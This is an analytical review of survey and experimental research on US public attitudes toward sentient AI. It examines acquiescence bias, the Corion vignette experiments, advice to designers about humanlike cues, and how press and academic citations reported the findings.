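The team did not ask people why they supported a ban, but the 2021 correlations offer some clues. If most supporters were worried about AI suffering, more cautious people should also have shown more moral consideration for sentient AI, but the two were uncorrelated. More cautious people did perceive more threat. They also predicted that, if sentient AI became widespread, its welfare would be a less important social issue and would have less need of advocates. Support was also stronger for banning the development of sentient AI than for banning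 its use as labour without its consent, although Pauketat and colleagues point out that some respondents may not think "consent" applies to a machine.

This suggests that fear of danger was the more common motive, but the evidence is weak. Two of the three questions in the caution index are about AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which people might oppose for reasons unrelated to AI suffering. A correlation near zero could also result from two groups, one motivated by compassion and the other by fear, whose answers roughly cancel out. In the Supplement, the ban on sentient AI had more support than the ban on smarter-than-human AI, which is odd if people were thinking only of danger, though "sentient" may sound more frightening to people who know the word from films about robot uprisings.

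### The tendency to agree

Another explanation for high support on both sides is that some people agree with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. It is a particular worry for AIMS because most of the moral and policy questions ask for agreement with a statement, and many people had probably never thought about the subject. A respondent who chose "somewhat agree" every time would be counted as supporting bans, welfare standards, respect and subservience.

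Pauketat and colleagues considered this problem in their report on the first wave, along with the possibility that people gave the answers they thought most respectable. They replied that respondents had also endorsed less positive statements about AI, namely that it is threatening and should be subservient. This is a fair answer to the second problem, since people who wanted to appear kind to machines would be unlikely to demand their subservience. It doesn't answer the first, because people who habitually agree with statements would have endorsed those too.

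The Supplement contains a better test, in which Anthis and colleagues asked about a pause in AI development in two opposite wordings. Support for the pause was 69.1% with one and 65.9% with the other. If the tendency to agree raised one figure and lowered the other by the same amount, it shifted each by only about 1.6 points. This suggests that it had little effect on measured support for the pause. However, the pause was in the news in 2023, and many respondents may already have had a view on it. The tendency to agree is likely to be stronger on questions that are new to people, such as whether a sentient AI deserves protection from retaliatory punishment.

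Other results also limit how much of the moral concern a habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain. Most people with an opinion rejected legal rights, so they were not agreeing with every statement. The 2021 questionnaire also had two statements that go against moral concern, including one that humans may use artificial beings however they want. People who agreed less with these two statements showed more moral consideration for AI, whereas habitual agreement would have pushed the relationship in the opposite direction.

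In the 2024 comparison of panels, though, Pauketat and colleagues found that the usual panels scored higher than the Prolific sample on all six indices they compared, including perceived threat, caution and concern for the treatment of sentient AI. This could mean that people in the usual panels took AI more seriously, as both a danger and a possible victim, or that they were readier to agree or to choose high numbers. The team could help distinguish these explanations by giving a random half of respondents a reversed version of each statement. A few of their questions already allow a partial version of this test.

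## The advice to designers and the paper's reception

The paper's advice to designers became more specific between its two versions. In the July 2024 preprint, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis and colleagues broadly advised designers to expect very different reactions to AI that seems to have a mind, and to proceed with caution. They added that perceptions of mind may strengthen, weaken or complicate the ways people already treat computers. By April 2025, when they announced the published version with its more specific advice, they had also changed the title to cover "other digital minds". The new title suits the advice, since companies already sell chatbots that appear to have minds, whether or not sentient AI exists.

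Anthis and colleagues want designers to start by explaining to users what a system is and what it can do. Explanation has limits, because even the developers of large language models can't fully say why a model gives a particular answer. Where explanation isn't possible, designers should adjust the system's human-like cues, for example by making a chatbot say "I" more or less often, or express more or less sympathy.

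How warm or feeling a system should seem depends on the system, and the paper contrasts mental health chatbots with self-driving cars. Some warmth may help a distressed person open up to a chatbot, but too much could leave them dependent on it. A passenger gains little from thinking a car has feelings, and mainly needs to know what it can handle on the road.

The adjustments are meant to prevent four kinds of error, which the preprint illustrates as follows:

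| | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | A user hands a complex task to a system that can't make the decisions it requires | A user neglects a helpful system, or takes no precautions against an unpredictable one |
| **Experience** | A child grows attached to a companion chatbot and neglects real friendships | People abuse robots for fun, or humans and advanced AI come into conflict |

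The advice to policymakers is also to be cautious, but it is less detailed. In the Supplement, 48.9% of respondents said AI development was too fast and only 2.5% said it was too slow.

### From opinions to design

The survey didn't show respondents an AI system or measure their behaviour. Anthis and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the lack of any experiment on what causes people to respond socially to AI. The survey does support the claim that users differ. Young adults were more than twice as likely as older adults to say that sentient AI exists, so a company can't assume that its customers share one view of AI minds. But the survey didn't test how an AI's use of the word "I" or a sympathetic tone affects either group.

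The preprint gives the example of younger adults, who tend to have better digital skills and also see more mind in AI. Advanced AI could widen the skills gap between generations if seeing a mind in it helps people use it productively, or narrow the gap if seeing a mind confuses them or makes them rely on AI too much. Anthis and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and a designer would need to know which is right before strengthening or weakening any cue that suggests a mind.

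Researchers have also long disputed whether beliefs drive these reactions at all. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social habits, such as politeness, to ordinary computers. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that this behaviour was "mindless", since the participants knew that a computer isn't a person. Anthis and colleagues reply that many of their respondents readily attributed mental faculties to AI. That is a fair reason to doubt that every social response is mindless, but a questionnaire rating is weak evidence of why the same person thanks a chatbot.

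If Nass and Moon are right, explaining the system may change what users believe without changing how they act. Comșa cites a similar suggestion by neuroscientist Anil Seth, who compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to an illusion that persists after people know it is false. Comșa also reports a 2025 finding by Colombatto and colleagues that people who see more consciousness in an AI may be less willing to follow its advice. A cue that makes a system seem both more capable and more conscious could therefore raise trust through the first effect and lower it through the second.

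### Too much compared with what?

Identifying a case of overattribution requires knowing which capacities the system actually has. For agency, an engineer can often test this, for example by checking whether an AI agent can book a flight unaided. If it can't, a user who expects it to has overattributed agency. Nobody has a comparable test for experience, and Anthis and colleagues take no position on whether any AI is sentient, so they can't say whether someone who grieves for a deleted companion chatbot is making a mistake.

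Expert opinion might serve as a substitute. Anthis and colleagues lean this way in the preprint, writing that underattribution could become a bigger risk as more experts come to believe that AI has these faculties. This works fairly well while experts nearly agree. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that any AI had subjective experience in 2024, so a user who was certain that a chatbot of that year felt pain disagreed sharply with them.

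The same researchers' median estimate for 2034 was a 25% chance that such a system exists, and at those odds it is hard to say what impression a chatbot should give. When Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of them whether AI that can suffer could ever exist, about two-thirds said yes and a third said no. Most AI researchers aren't specialists in consciousness, and the specialists haven't agreed on a theory of it.

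A system's abilities are a better standard, though a limited one. A company can check whether its chatbot remembers last week's conversation or starts tasks without being asked, and can tell users. Much of the harm in the companion example also doesn't depend on whether the chatbot feels. Anthis and colleagues point out that the company can raise the subscription price or cut off access, which would hurt a dependent user either way. But then the aim is to prevent dependence, and overattribution is no longer relevant. The opposite error is cruelty to something that can suffer, and no list of abilities establishes whether a system can suffer.

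The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2023 that AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status. He thinks systems that merit moral concern should evoke it, and other systems shouldn't make users feel guilty about switching them off. Anthis and colleagues mention this position approvingly in one sentence of the preprint. It is stricter than adjusting cues to suit the product, because it would forbid a useful humanlike feature if it misled users about what they owed the system. To deal with the shortage of facts, Schwitzgebel says developers should avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. That could rule out many systems, because experts are so unsettled on the question.

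Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He was worried about AI that merely seems conscious, which would remember its users, claim to have experiences and appear to want things. He thought companies could build it within a few years, mostly with existing techniques, and that its appearance alone would lead many people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He therefore wanted developers to leave out the signs of consciousness. This policy is easy to apply because developers only ever have to reduce those signs. But if a future system did have experiences, the policy would hide them and make underattribution the default.

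Comșa proposes that a chatbot asked whether it is conscious should state the uncertainty. It would explain that its fluency isn't trustworthy evidence, that most experts think current models are not conscious, and that nobody knows how expert opinion will change. Comșa also suggests that the answer avoid the word "I", because it is confusing for a system to speak as a person while doubting that it is one. This proposal depends least on facts that nobody has, but it covers only what a chatbot says about itself, so a company could adopt it and still give the chatbot a flirtatious voice.

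### Telling people that an AI feels

Members of the survey team have also run experiments on some of these questions, starting before ChatGPT came out. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, analysed answers from 2,702 US adults who each read a randomly assigned description of Corion, an invented AI assistant. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and chose to read about wind instead of doing calculations, while the non-autonomous version "cannot turn themselves on ever". The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient version felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

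The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, and the second, with 256, varied only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
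| Thinking AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Thinking fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Seeing AI as harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Supporting bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The descriptions changed people's view of Corion far more than their view of AI in general. Pauketat and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). These averages include the checks on whether participants had absorbed the description, which showed effects of around 3 in the first two experiments. Sentience still has the larger average effect without the checks, but the averages are much larger than the effects on moral attitudes or fear.

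Results on fear were mixed. In two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, everyone learned about both autonomy and sentience. Autonomy again made AI seem more harmful, but sentience no longer did. Sentience had raised support for bans in the second experiment, but it lowered support slightly in the third and didn't change it in the fourth.

People who read about only one of the two qualities tended to infer the other, which is a more useful result for designers. Those who read only that Corion had feelings rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, and those who read only that it was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient. A designer who gives a chatbot a warmer manner may therefore also make it seem more independent than it is.

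This spillover was much smaller when the description covered both qualities. For two groups of similar size, the test statistic *F* that Pauketat and colleagues report converts roughly to

*d* ≈ 2 × √(*F* ÷ number of participants).

The effect size of sentience on perceived autonomy was 1.64 in the second experiment and about 0.44 in the third (calculated from *F* = 36.62 as 2 × √(36.62 ÷ 741)). People apparently infer what they haven't been told, and do so much less when they have the information. This is some support for prioritizing explanation over adjusting cues.

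Still, these participants read statements of fact about an imaginary machine. When a real chatbot says "I feel sad", the user has to decide whether to believe it. The experiments didn't test that decision or record any behaviour. A 2026 study by Kang and colleagues, which Comșa describes, came closer to actual cues by having participants in Korea read samples of chatbot conversation and judge how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. Chatbots that reflected on their own thinking or showed emotion got higher ratings, and those that displayed more knowledge got lower ones. These are correlations from a small sample, but they suggest that "human-like" is too crude a description of the features designers would be adjusting.

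### Press coverage and later use of the figures

The first coverage followed the Sentience Institute's press release in October 2023. Williams (2023), in *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT*, repeated most of the release for a technology news site, including the headline figures of 20% who think some AI is already sentient and 69% who support a ban. Further down, Williams included the 37% who weren't sure about present sentience and the 43% who said no. But neither the article nor the text of the release puts the 69% in context by including the 61.5% that the identical question got in the main wave that spring. Williams also reports that 27% trust AI's creators to keep control of it, 27% are unsure and 26% don't trust them, which leaves a fifth of respondents unaccounted for.

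After the preprint came out, *New Scientist* covered the survey, and BroBible, an entertainment site, summarised that coverage. The BroBible article explains "sentient" as "self-aware", although the survey defined it in terms of positive and negative experiences. It also reports that one-fifth of respondents believe AI is already sentient and adds "(it isn't)", presenting their belief as a mistake.

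Some academic citations also leave out qualifications. Comșa, who has no apparent connection to the survey team, writes that around 20% of US adults think sentient AI already exists, but doesn't mention that nearly 40% were unsure. On legal rights, Comșa uses the Supplement's 26.8%, the right figure for AI in general, but doesn't say that it excludes people with no opinion. The survey team also made an error in the Corion paper, where Pauketat and colleagues swap two 2021 figures by saying that 69% thought AI may harm people in the US and 65% thought it may harm future generations.

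The most detailed further analysis of the Supplement, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, including Anthis, 2025), also involves the survey team. It examined which attitudes go with support for slowing AI development or banning advanced AI. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. Among people with similar demographic traits, exposure to AI and levels of trust, perceived risk one standard deviation higher was associated with support 0.49 standard deviations higher for a slowdown and 0.59 higher for bans.

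The tendency to agree with survey statements may account for some of that link, since respondents could express perceived risk or support for bans only by agreeing with items. The slowdown measure includes a reversed item, which partly reduces this problem. In the preprint, 71.0% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development and 36.7% agreed with one opposing it, so at least about 8% must have agreed with both.

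Bullock and colleagues also report that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with similar trust in AI companies and AI technology. Americans who trust the government tend to trust those too, so as a group they aren't especially keen on regulation. The study's index of government trust had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). Its most direct question, about how far people trust governments as part of the AI system, correlated negatively with both (−0.28 and −0.20). Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish what causes what.

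*World-making for a future with sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025), another follow-up from the team, found that mind perception, the tendency to anthropomorphise and political orientation all helped predict what people expect from a future with sentient AI. According to Pauketat, another project compared how people perceive 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, because most social science treats AI as a single thing. This comparison should be more useful to designers than answers about "robots/AIs" in general.

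There is little independent criticism of the paper. Comșa uses its figures as evidence of public attitudes without examining how the team obtained them. The most thorough published check on the sampling is the team's own comparison with Prolific.
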